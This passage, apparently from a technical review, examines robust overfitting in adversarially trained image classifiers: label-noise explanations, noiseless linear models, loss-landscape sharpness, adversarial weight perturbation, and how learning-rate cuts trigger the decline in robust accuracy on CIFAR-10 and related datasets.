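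The table gives their results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. The fixed settings, T = 2 and λ = 0.5, come from Chen and colleagues' work on self-distillation.

| Dataset | Training labels | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
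| CIFAR-10 | Original | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 | 82.67 → 84.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softened, fixed settings | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 | 82.89 → 85.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Recalibrated | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 | 84.26 → 84.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 24.79 | 19.75 | 5.04 | 57.33 → 57.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softened, fixed settings | 25.77 | 23.58 | 2.19 | 57.24 → 60.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Recalibrated | 26.36 | 26.24 | 0.12 | 58.80 → 59.05 |
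| Tiny-ImageNet | Original | 17.20 | 15.40 | 1.80 | 47.72 → 47.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Softened, fixed settings | 17.86 | 17.18 | 0.68 | 47.73 → 48.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Recalibrated | 18.29 | 18.39 | −0.10 | 47.46 → 47.56 |

Recalibration almost eliminates the decline and raises the peak by 1.1 to 1.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the final checkpoint is 1.45 points more robust than the best checkpoint of plain PGD training. The fixed settings give slightly higher final clean accuracy on all three datasets.

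The method also works on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet 34-10 fell only from a peak of 54.17% to a final 53.71%, which was 7.7 points higher than with the original labels. With TRADES on the ResNet-18, recalibration cut the drop from 2.97 to 0.36 points but raised the peak by only 0.25 points. The method's main drawback is that it needs an extra adversarial training run to produce the first network.

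These results show that the softness of the labels matters, and that tuning it on validation data works better than a fixed setting. They do not show that the new labels match the true ones, because the method tunes its predictions to the original labels of perturbed validation images, and Dong and colleagues consider such labels noisy. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that two settings for the whole dataset cannot correct each image's label individually.

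Soft labels also limit how far training can push the network's scores apart. With an original label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores for cat and dog grows. With a label of 85% cat and 15% dog, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.7 and rises beyond that. Recalibration could therefore help even if the original labels were correct.

### Robust overfitting without label noise

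The strongest evidence that robust overfitting does not require label noise comes from Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They studied linear classifiers on artificial data, with d inputs per example drawn at random from a normal distribution. The label depends only on the sign of the first input. When d is much larger than the number of training examples, a linear classifier can fit every perturbed training example perfectly.

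An ordinary ℓ∞ attack can change true labels in this task. With a budget of 0.1, it can reverse the sign of the first input in the about 8% of examples where that input is within 0.1 of zero. Dong and colleagues describe this kind of label noise, but here the true labels are known.

Donhauser and colleagues removed the noise by forbidding the attack from changing the first input. Training then minimizes

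$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\Big(1+e^{-\left(y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1\right)}\Big)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The label yᵢ is 1 or −1, and ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ is the classifier's score for example i. The attack can shift this score by up to ε‖θ⊥‖₁, where ‖θ⊥‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the irrelevant inputs. The last term is an ℓ2 penalty, and its strength λ is unrelated to the mixing weight above. As λ approaches zero, training drives the adversarial loss to zero and finds the classifier that fits every perturbed example with the widest possible margin.

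That classifier had a higher robust error on new data than one with a well-chosen penalty. At a budget of 0.1, the results were nearly the same whether or not the attack could change true labels, so the 8% noise made little difference. Stopping gradient descent early also gave a lower robust error than running it to the end.

To show that this was not peculiar to their simulations, Donhauser and colleagues derived exact formulas for the robust error as the number of inputs, d, and the number of examples grow in a fixed ratio, with a perturbation budget that shrinks as 1/√d. The formulas have no simple closed form, so they solved them numerically and found a higher error without the penalty than with it. Simulations with 1,000 training examples closely matched these predictions. *Maximizing the robust margin provably overfits on noiseless data*, a companion paper by the same five researchers,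 presents the result as a challenge to explanations based on noise or problematic training examples.

Donhauser and colleagues think the harm comes from examples near the boundary between the classes. The first input gives these examples only a small margin. The classifier widens it by putting weight on irrelevant inputs that happen to agree with the examples' labels. Suppose it gives 8,000 irrelevant inputs a weight of 0.001 each. Together they typically shift the score of a new example by only about 0.09, but an attack with a budget of 0.1 can shift it by 0.8. With the penalty, the classifier can leave a few examples with a narrow margin and rely more on the first input. Simulations support this explanation, but Donhauser and colleagues present it as a conjecture.

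They also looked for robust overfitting in small neural networks that distinguish handwritten ones from threes. They first removed every image that any of three test networks took more than 100 epochs to fit. Robust accuracy still fell significantly between the best and final checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than the linear model provides, because removing difficult images does not rule out noise from the perturbations. It is also unclear whether the networks were adversarially trained, because the paper describes attacks only on the test images.

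### When label noise helps

In the linear model, wrong labels can reduce robust overfitting. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough training labels, the classifier without a penalty could no longer fit all the data, and its robust error fell. Large perturbations that could change the true labels had a similar effect. Wei and colleagues found smaller drops in deep networks at budgets above 8/255, which would fit this pattern. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen penalty always worked better.

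Zhang and colleagues (2022) train deep networks with NoiLIn, a method that randomly changes some training labels in each epoch and changes more of them if robust accuracy on a validation set falls. They report that this significantly reduces robust overfitting in both PGD training and TRADES.

NoiLIn's success is compatible with Dong and colleagues' label-noise explanation, though it seems to contradict it, because the flipped labels change every epoch and the network cannot memorize a fixed set of errors. If 10% of labels change at random in each epoch, each image has its original label in about 90% of epochs. Over many epochs, this resembles training on a label that gives the original class 90% probability, much like the softened labels that Dong and colleagues recommend. NoiLIn's success is also compatible with Donhauser and colleagues' view that fitting the training data too closely is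 harmful.

### What remains of the label-noise explanation?

Donhauser and colleagues show that robust overfitting can occur without label noise, but noise may still contribute to it in deep networks. Their linear model differs from the CIFAR-10 experiments in at least two ways. Its clean accuracy falls along with its robust accuracy, whereas clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually rises slightly. It also shows almost no overfitting under ℓ2 attacks, but deep networks do overfit under them.

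Fitting the training data closely isn't necessarily harmful either. Shi and colleagues proved that some deep networks can reach an arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still be robust on new data, if the data is high quality, the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is small. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that adversarial training would find them.

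Donhauser and colleagues' comparison in the linear model would be a good test for deep networks. Researchers would need artificial images whose true labels are known even after perturbation. They could then train one network with attacks that can change those labels and another with attacks that cannot. A much smaller decline in the second network would be direct evidence that label noise matters.

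## Does a sharper loss landscape explain it, and does flattening help?

The weight loss landscape gets sharper as robust overfitting sets in, but sharpness doesn't reliably predict how robust a network will be on new images. Training that flattens the landscape helps. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a method from 2020, prevents most of the decline in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and also raises its peak, though flatness may not be the only reason.

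This explanation concerns the weights, whereas those based on hard examples or label noise concern the training data. Training finds weights where the loss on the training images is low, but the best weights for new images usually lie some distance away. The loss stays low over that distance if the landscape is flat, but if it is sharp, even a small mismatch between training and test images can raise the test loss considerably.

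### Measuring sharpness under attack

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang moved a trained network's weights θ a distance s along a random direction d and plotted the adversarial loss:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+s\,d,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

They drew d from a normal distribution and rescaled it so that each part had the same length as the filter it would change. A filter is a small group of weights that a convolutional layer applies across the whole image. Without the rescaling, the same shift would be a much larger change for a network with small weights than for one with large weights.

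Because the maximum is inside the sum, PGD has to attack the images again at every value of s. Two earlier studies had attacked the original network once and reused the same perturbed images at every point, and neither found the expected link between sharpness and robust generalization. Reusing perturbations can make the landscape look much flatter than it is, because they were made for the original weights. Suppose an image has an adversarial loss of 1.0 at those weights. After a shift, the old perturbation might give a loss of 1.2 and a fresh one 1.8, so reusing the old one would show a rise of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

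The curves looked similar along ten random directions, so a single direction is fairly representative. Plotting two directions at once took about four days per network on one graphics card, compared with two hours for one direction.

In the ResNet-18 run described earlier, the landscape stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked, then grew sharper as the robust generalization gap widened. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with VGG-19 and a Wide ResNet, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and under ℓ2 attacks. Sharpness and the gap began to grow together even when the starting point changed. They began to grow after about ten epochs on SVHN, and at about epochs 120 and 175 with two schedules that lower the learning rate smoothly. This correlation does not show that one causes the other.

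### Why the flattest network was not the most robust

Wu and colleagues also compared plain PGD training with four alternatives: early stopping, TRADES, MART (which gives misclassified examples more weight) and RST (which adds unlabelled photographs). All four had a smaller gap and a flatter landscape than plain training, and the methods with smaller gaps had flatter landscapes.

Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between robust training and test accuracy, but not the highest robust test accuracy. The early-stopped network classified only about 60% of its perturbed training images correctly, so its robust test accuracy was modest despite the small gap. Flatness therefore helps only if the network has also learned enough from its training set.

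### A measure that ignores the scale of the weights

Flatness is difficult to judge from plots. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that the loss landscape of a network trained with AWP looked flat along random directions but very sharp along directions chosen to raise the loss. Training with small batches made a network more robust even though its landscape looked less flat.

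They replaced the plots with two numbers. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in adversarial loss under random weight shifts ν:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),\qquad \|\nu_l\|_2\le\xi\,\|\theta_l\|_2\ \text{for each layer } l$$

Worst-case sharpness replaces the average with the largest rise in loss that PGD can find by changing the weights and images together. Random shifts could be up to half the length of each layer's weights (ξ = 0.5), but the worst-case search used shifts well under 1% of the weights' length because the loss climbs quickly in the steepest directions. Stutz and colleagues averaged both measures over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Lower values mean a flatter landscape.

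Limiting the shift relative to each layer's weights makes the measures independent of scale. In a ResNet, a normalization step follows each convolutional layer, so halving the layer's weights leaves the predictions essentially unchanged, but it does change the Hessian. For one adversarially trained ResNet-18, halving these weights raised the Hessian's largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 7,936, and doubling them lowered it to 505. Worst-case sharpness stayed between 6.48 and 6.50, and average-case sharpness stayed between 1.21 and 1.36. The largest eigenvalue is therefore a poor way to compare different networks, though it can track overfitting within one run, where it did rise along with robust test loss.

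### How closely does sharpness follow robustness?

During plain PGD training, average-case and worst-case sharpness both rose along with robust test loss once overfitting began. Across many networks trained in different ways, Stutz and colleagues found that robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness and 0.54 with worst-case sharpness. The average-case correlation fell to 0.27 when they measured sharpness on clean images, so the measurement has to include the attack.

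The table shows some of their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracies are under AutoAttack on the 1,000 test images, and both sharpness values are for the final network. Entropy-SGD is a training method designed to find flat regions, AutoAugment applies strong random changes to the training images, and SiLU is a smooth activation function.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, early-stopped → final (%) | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
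|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 45.4 → 37.2 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 46.0 → 38.8 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU | 46.3 → 40.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 43.1 → 41.4 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 46.6 → 43.3 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 46.4 → 45.7 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 46.5 → 46.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The methods with small declines all have fairly flat landscapes, but their order by flatness only loosely matches their order by robustness. Entropy-SGD has the lowest average-case sharpness in the table, yet its final network is 4.3 points less robust than the one trained with AWP. The SiLU network has higher average-case sharpness than the plain one but ends up 2.8 points more robust. AutoAugment reduced worst-case sharpness much more than AWP did, even though only AWP directly targets it.

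The correlation of 0.85 is also less impressive than it looks, because it is with robust loss rather than robust accuracy. With ten classes, random guessing gives a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), but an overfitted network's robust test loss can reach about 4 because the network is very confident in its wrong answers. Making those answers less confident lowers the loss without correcting many of them. Label smoothing, for example, nearly halved average-case sharpness but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

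Overconfidence may create part of the correlation between sharpness and robust loss. Stutz and colleagues calculated both from the same test images, and an overconfident network's loss is likely to be high and to change a lot when its weights move. Average-case sharpness on training images, which avoids this overlap, still predicted robust test loss, but less closely.

### A test on 1,344 networks

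A larger study in 2023 found little evidence that sharpness predicts the robust generalization gap. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, varying eight choices, including architecture, training method, batch size, early stopping and the use of AWP. They calculated each measure on the training images, then compared the networks' ranking by that measure with their ranking by gap under 10-step PGD.

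The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If sharpness predicted the gap, the values would be clearly positive. The middle column covers only networks with an average adversarial training loss of at most 1.5. For the last column, Kim and colleagues grouped networks with similar adversarial training losses and averaged the correlations within the groups.

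| Sharpness measure | All networks | Low adversarial training loss | Similar adversarial training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss under an adversarial weight shift | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Scale-invariant version of the same measure | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average-case sharpness of Stutz and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |

None of the values is clearly positive. The negative values in the first column may partly reflect that it includes networks with standard training. These networks fail on nearly all perturbed images in both the training and test sets, so their gap is close to zero however sharp their landscape is. The middle column leaves out these networks, and its values are closer to zero.

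One flatness measure did much better, with a correlation of 0.59. It records how far the weights can move before accuracy on perturbed images changes much. Kim and colleagues attributed the higher correlation mainly to the measure separating robust networks from non-robust ones. Among networks with low adversarial training loss, the correlation dropped to 0.26.

Stutz and colleagues looked at robust loss on test images, not the gap between training and test robustness, so Kim and colleagues' results do not simply contradict the earlier ones. When Kim and colleagues compared average-case sharpness with robust test accuracy, the correlation was −0.42, meaning flatter networks tended to be more robust. Sharpness seems more closely related to how robust a network is than to how much robustness it loses between training and test images.

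The adversarial training loss predicted the gap far better, with a correlation of −0.78. Networks that fitted their perturbed training images more closely tended to have larger gaps. Sharpness and the gap may therefore rise together during a run because both result from closer fitting.

*Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures for ordinary deep networks, gives another reason for caution. It argues that a measure that captures the real cause of good generalization should stay stable under small changes in training that barely affect performance. Worst-case sharpness looks doubtful by this standard. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their plain network with the same recipe, its worst-case sharpness fell from 6.49 to 5.1, a change too large to ignore given the differences between many of their methods.

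### How adversarial weight perturbation works

Changing sharpness directly is a better test than comparing networks that differ in many other ways. Wu and colleagues started from the adversarial loss, written here as ρ(θ), and added the amount by which it rises when the weights shift by v. The sum ρ(θ) + [ρ(θ + v) − ρ(θ)] is just ρ(θ + v), so the network trains on the loss at the shifted weights. AWP uses the worst shift within a limit:

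$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Each image gets its own perturbation δᵢ, but all images share one weight shift v. In practice, AWP finds a new shift for each training batch.

The limit γ applies to each layer l separately, relative to the size of its weights. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weight vector has length 20 can shift by at most 0.1. The same absolute limit for every layer would make little sense because layers differ in scale. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

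One training update has four steps:

1. PGD attacks each image in the batch, using the current weights θ.
2. With the perturbed images held fixed, the method calculates the gradient of the batch loss with respect to the weights and shifts each layer uphill by its full allowance: $v_l=\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\,g_l/\|g_l\|$, where g_l is the layer's gradient.
3. At the shifted weights θ + v, it calculates a new gradient on the same perturbed images and takes the usual training step downhill.
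4. It subtracts v to undo the shift.

The overall change, with learning rate η, is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\rho(\theta+v)$$

AWP subtracts the weight perturbation v after each update, because otherwise the weights would stay shifted in a direction that raises the loss. This leaves only a training step whose direction depends on the loss at the shifted weights. The same shift raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one, so AWP favours the flatter of two minima with the same ordinary loss.

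AWP adds about 8% to training time. With a 10-step attack, ordinary adversarial training needs eleven gradient calculations per batch, ten for the images and one for the weights, and AWP adds one more. Wu and colleagues also tried finding the weight shift in five or ten steps, and alternating several times between attacking the images and shifting the weights. These slower versions improved robustness little, if at all.

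### What AWP achieves

The table shows Wu and colleagues' results for a pre-activation ResNet-18, with and without AWP. They trained for 200 epochs with 10-step PGD, tested with 20-step PGD, and averaged the results over five runs. The perturbation limits were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2.

| Dataset | Norm | Plain PGD, best → final (%) | With AWP, best → final (%) | Drop without AWP (points) | Drop with AWP (points) |
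|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 52.79 → 44.44 | 55.39 → 54.73 | 8.35 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 69.15 → 65.93 | 72.69 → 72.08 | 3.22 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 27.22 → 20.82 | 30.71 → 30.28 | 6.40 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 41.33 → 35.27 | 45.60 → 44.66 | 6.06 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 53.36 → 44.49 | 59.12 → 55.87 | 8.87 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 66.87 → 65.03 | 72.57 → 67.73 | 1.84 | 4.84 |

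With AWP, the decline in robust accuracy almost disappears on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the final checkpoint beats the best one trained without it. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, the gain is 1.9 points. Early stopping cannot provide this gain, and cutout, mixup and weight penalties did not provide it either, as in Rice and colleagues' tests.

On SVHN, by contrast, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks still falls by 3.25 points with AWP. Under ℓ2 attacks, AWP makes the drop larger, because it raises the peak by 5.7 points but the final accuracy by only 2.7, so early stopping is still worthwhile on SVHN.

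AWP's effect on clean accuracy also varies. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, it lowers final clean accuracy from 84.56% to 81.11%. On CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ attacks, it makes almost no difference, and in the other four cases it raises clean accuracy by 0.8 to 3.9 points.

Under AutoAttack, AWP still prevents most of the decline on CIFAR-10, but its gain at the peak appears smaller. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, AWP reduced the drop from 8.2 points to 0.7. With early stopping, the AWP network was only 1.0 point ahead of the plain one, a difference of 10 of the 1,000 test images. Wu and colleagues measured a 2.6-point gain under PGD, but the two groups trained their networks differently, so AutoAttack's greater strength may not account for the whole difference.

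Wu and colleagues used AutoAttack only on Wide ResNets, at their best checkpoints. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The last two methods use extra data, either for pretraining or during adversarial training.

| Training method | AutoAttack without AWP (%) | AutoAttack with AWP (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.60 | 54.04 | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 |
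| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 3.13 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | 2.47 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | 0.52 |

AWP improves every method, though the TRADES gain is probably somewhat overstated. The TRADES baseline of 53.08% matches the published TRADES network, which was trained with a lower weight decay than Wu and colleagues used. The gain from AWP is about 2.4 points over Pang and colleagues' TRADES network, which used the higher weight decay.

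### Why random shifts fail

Adding random noise to the weights would be a simpler way to look for flat regions. Wu and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18, with shifts from 0.01% to 200% of the norm of the weights. Shifts of up to 30% hardly changed robust test accuracy, and accuracy began to fall at about 60%. AWP achieved its gains with shifts of 0.1% to 1%.

A random direction almost never lines up with the directions in which the loss rises steeply. In a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, a random shift of length 1 typically moves the weights only about 0.0003 along any particular direction. AWP instead follows the gradient, so it can put its whole shift where the loss rises quickly.

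Randomly shifting the weights by as much as their own norm flattened the loss landscape about as much as an AWP shift of 0.5% of that norm, at least along random directions. It did not make the network more robust, because so much noise kept the network from learning the training images well. Two networks can therefore have similarly flat landscapes by this measure but very different robustness.

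### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues justified AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that limits the error of a network whose weights are partly random. Let R be the robust error on new images, R̂ the robust error on n training images, and u a random weight shift from a normal distribution. With probability at least 1 − p,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[R(\theta+u)\big]\le \hat R(\theta)+\Big\{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\hat R(\theta+u)\big]-\hat R(\theta)\Big\}+4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac{2n}{p}\Big)}$$

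The term in braces is the average rise in training error under random shifts, so it measures sharpness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the distribution of shifted weights is from a "prior" distribution centred on zero. Wu and colleagues set the standard deviation of u to a constant a times the length of the weights, which makes the last term constant. They then argued that the average rise can't exceed the worst-case rise, which AWP keeps small.

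This argument makes AWP plausible but does not explain the results. The bound requires a prior that does not depend on the training data, as Xu and Zhang state in their version. But here the prior's width depends on the length of the trained weights, and therefore on the data.

The constant is also far too large to ignore. Wu and colleagues give the KL term as 1/(2a). For a ResNet-18, a random shift 0.5% as long as the weight vector means that a is about 0.0000015. With 50,000 training images, the last term is about 10. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound allows any amount of overfitting. The usual formula for two such normal distributions gives 1/(2a²), which would make the term even larger.

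The argument also wrongly implies that directly reducing the average rise in loss under random weight shifts should work at least as well as AWP, since that average is the term in the bound. Small random shifts barely raise the loss of a plain network, even though its gap can exceed 40 points, so the sharpness term must be close to zero for shifts of this size and cannot account for the gap. Xu and Zhang criticize existing bounds more broadly because they describe a network at one moment and so cannot explain why robust accuracy rises and later falls.

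### Does AWP work because it flattens?

The most direct evidence that AWP acts through flatness comes from Wu and colleagues, who varied the size of the shift, γ. As γ increased, the landscape flattened and the robust generalization gap shrank, but robust test accuracy improved only up to a point. The largest shift, 2%, gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap but lowered both training and test accuracy. Xu and Zhang likewise suggest that AWP may penalize curvature too heavily, based on measurements covered in the next section.

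AWP also stops the network from fitting its training images closely, and this, rather than the flattening, could be why it helps. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on training images at the end of training, measured with AutoAttack, was 56.9% with AWP and 89.3% without it. Yu and colleagues later based a weight-shifting method on this effect, treating very low losses, not sharpness, as the problem.

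AWP probably does more than stop the network from fitting the training set closely. Wu and colleagues' early-stopped network also had a training accuracy of about 60%, but its test accuracy was 2.6 points below the best result with AWP. This comparison is only rough because the training figures come from different networks and attacks. A cleaner test would compare checkpoints with and without AWP that have the same robust accuracy on the training set. If the AWP checkpoints were still more robust on new images, AWP would have to be helping in some other way as well.

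## Why does the decline begin when the learning rate drops?

A lower learning rate lets a network fit its perturbed training images more closely, and much of what it learns that way fails on new images. Experiments on CIFAR-10 leave little doubt that cutting the learning rate triggers the decline, but researchers disagree about what the closer fit does to the network. The main proposed explanations are rising curvature, a training algorithm that has become too strong for the attack, and the loss of features that several classes share.

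### Gentler schedules

Robust test accuracy declines even when the learning rate falls gradually, so the decline does not require a sudden cut. Rice and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Besides the two schedules already described, one with ten small steps and one that rises to 0.2 before falling to zero, they tried lowering the rate linearly between epochs 100 and 150 and along a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero. Robust test accuracy changed more smoothly under the smoother schedules, but it still declined after its peak, and none of them reached the peak of the stepwise schedule.

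Rice and colleagues varied the learning rate used after the first cut at epoch 100. Lower rates gave higher peak robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255, so a large cut is useful, at least briefly.

| Learning rate after the cut | Best robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.7 |
| 0.03 | 52.2 |
| 0.01 | 53.3 |
| 0.008 | 53.9 |
| 0.006 | 54.0 |

Robust overfitting still followed. Making the cut earlier, at epochs 60 to 90, changed the peak by less than a point.

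These runs lack a control in which the learning rate never falls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran one on CIFAR-10 in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, and robust test accuracy held steady to the end of the run. When they cut the rate at different epochs, the decline followed each time. They also divided the rate at epoch 100 by factors of up to 20, and larger cuts led to larger declines. Only the learning rate differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that cutting it causes the decline.

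The decline seems to depend more on the learning rate being low than on lowering it. That would explain why robust test accuracy fell without a rate cut in Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs, which started at 0.01, and in their ImageNet run under ℓ∞ attacks, which stayed at 0.001.

The decline in Dong and colleagues' run at a constant learning rate of 0.1 is harder to explain, but without weight decay, the weights could keep growing. When a normalization step follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights slows its training about as much as cutting the learning rate to a quarter. A run at a constant rate may therefore behave as if its learning rate were gradually falling.

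### How the learning rate limits curvature

Xu and Zhang explain the timing through the stability of gradient descent. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature λ in some direction, one step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 30, the factor is −2, so each step overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. At η = 0.01 the factor is 0.7, so each step brings the weights closer to the bottom.

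Adversarial training normally uses momentum, which carries a fraction κ of the previous update direction into the next one. This raises the limit to

$$\lambda<\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

With the usual κ of 0.9, curvature can't exceed 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01, or 3,800 at 0.001. Stutz and colleagues put the largest eigenvalue of the ResNet-18 at 1,990, so the network would be stable only at the lowest of these rates.

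Xu and Zhang replicated the standard CIFAR-10 run and estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian after every epoch. The eigenvalues stayed small until epoch 100, then rose steadily as robust test accuracy declined. SVHN also fits this explanation, because its starting learning rate of 0.01 caps the largest eigenvalue at 380 from the first epoch.

A higher cap permits sharper regions but does not push the network into them. For that, Xu and Zhang rely on an approximation. When perturbations are small, the adversarial loss under an ℓ2 attack is roughly

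$$\hat L_\varepsilon(\theta)\approx\hat L(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\|_2$$

The second part measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the input, and training has to reduce it. Its own curvature in a weight direction v includes the term

$$\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\nabla_x L\;v\|_2^2}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

The numerator measures how fast the input gradient changes as the weights move, and the denominator is the network's sensitivity to its inputs. If training halves that sensitivity and the numerator stays the same, this term doubles, so the network can become more sensitive to changes in its weights.

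The argument is weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, which the main experiments use. For these attacks, the extra term counts only input values where the gradient of the loss is exactly zero, which should be rare. The measured eigenvalues are better evidence than the derivation. They are much larger in adversarially trained networks than in normally trained ones, especially at low learning rates.

### Why a cut helps first and harms later

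Robust test accuracy jumps right after the first cut, so the explanation also has to cover a benefit. Xu and Zhang find it in the random jitter of the weights. Each update uses only 128 images, so its gradient differs by chance from the gradient over the whole training set, and the weights never quite settle. Let γ be the variance of this gradient noise in one direction and σ² the resulting variance of the weights. Their bound on robust loss for new images includes the terms

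$$\frac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma_i^2\;-\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_i\ln\sigma_i^2$$

The first sum is the variance term, the average rise in loss caused by the jitter. The second, the entropy term, grows as the weights become more tightly concentrated, and β is a constant. Once the jitter reaches a steady state, each direction contributes to the variance term in proportion to

$$\lambda\sigma^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2-\eta\lambda/(1+\kappa)}$$

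Cutting the learning rate lowers η at once, while λ and γ take time to change. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest eigenvalues grew about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold. The table applies the formula to a direction that starts with a curvature of 20 and a noise variance of 1, both chosen for illustration.

| Moment | Learning rate | Curvature λ | Noise γ | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
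| Before the first cut | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Just after it | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Before the second cut | 0.01 | 80 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Just after it | 0.001 | 80 | 2 | 0.01 |

The values in the second and fourth rows assume the jitter has settled at the new learning rate. The fall from 1.06 to 0.05 corresponds to the jump in robust accuracy, and the rise to 0.13 corresponds to the decline.

In this example, the variance term drops again at the second learning rate cut, at epoch 150, and Xu and Zhang's own estimates show the same drop. But robust test accuracy jumps at the first cut, at epoch 100, and keeps falling after the second, so the variance term can't explain both outcomes.

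Curvature also contributes less than their account suggests. The weights vary less along a sharper direction, so λ nearly cancels out of λσ² unless it is close to the cap. In the table, the fourfold rise in curvature increases the term by a factor of only 1.2, and the rest of the increase comes from the doubling of the noise. If curvature had instead risen from 80 to 320, close to the cap of 380, it would have contributed a factor of five. The explanation therefore depends on how close the curvature is to the cap during training.

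The explanation also has a theoretical difficulty, because the variance term comes from the average robust loss on the training images and so does not measure the gap between training and test. Other terms in the bound limit that gap, including the entropy term, which increases at each cut. Xu and Zhang argue that this increase is too small to cancel the benefit. With their β of about 224, a tenfold shrinkage adds only about 0.1 over the 20 directions they measured, but it would add about 57,000 over all 11 million directions in a ResNet-18. They treat the measured terms as indicators of trends and do not claim to have computed the full bound.

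Changing the batch size tests the variance explanation directly, since larger batches average out more gradient noise. Xu and Zhang compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 images. Larger batches greatly reduced the noise and left curvature roughly unchanged, which should have lowered the variance term and lessened the decline. Instead, robust test performance declined more. Xu and Zhang attribute this result to the entropy term, although their main explanation treats that term as roughly constant between learning-rate cuts and attributes the decline to variance.

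The analysis assumes that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, that the loss is locally quadratic, and that gradient noise lines up with the directions of curvature. The paper's checks support the last assumption for adversarial training. The analysis calculates the spread of the weights, but researchers could measure it by training several copies of the network from one checkpoint with the batches in different orders.

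### Standard training and AWP

Standard training uses the same learning rate schedule but rarely overfits. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, the largest eigenvalues rose under both standard and adversarial training while the learning rate was 0.01. When the learning rate fell to 0.001, the eigenvalues under standard training dropped almost to zero and stayed there, while those under adversarial training kept rising.

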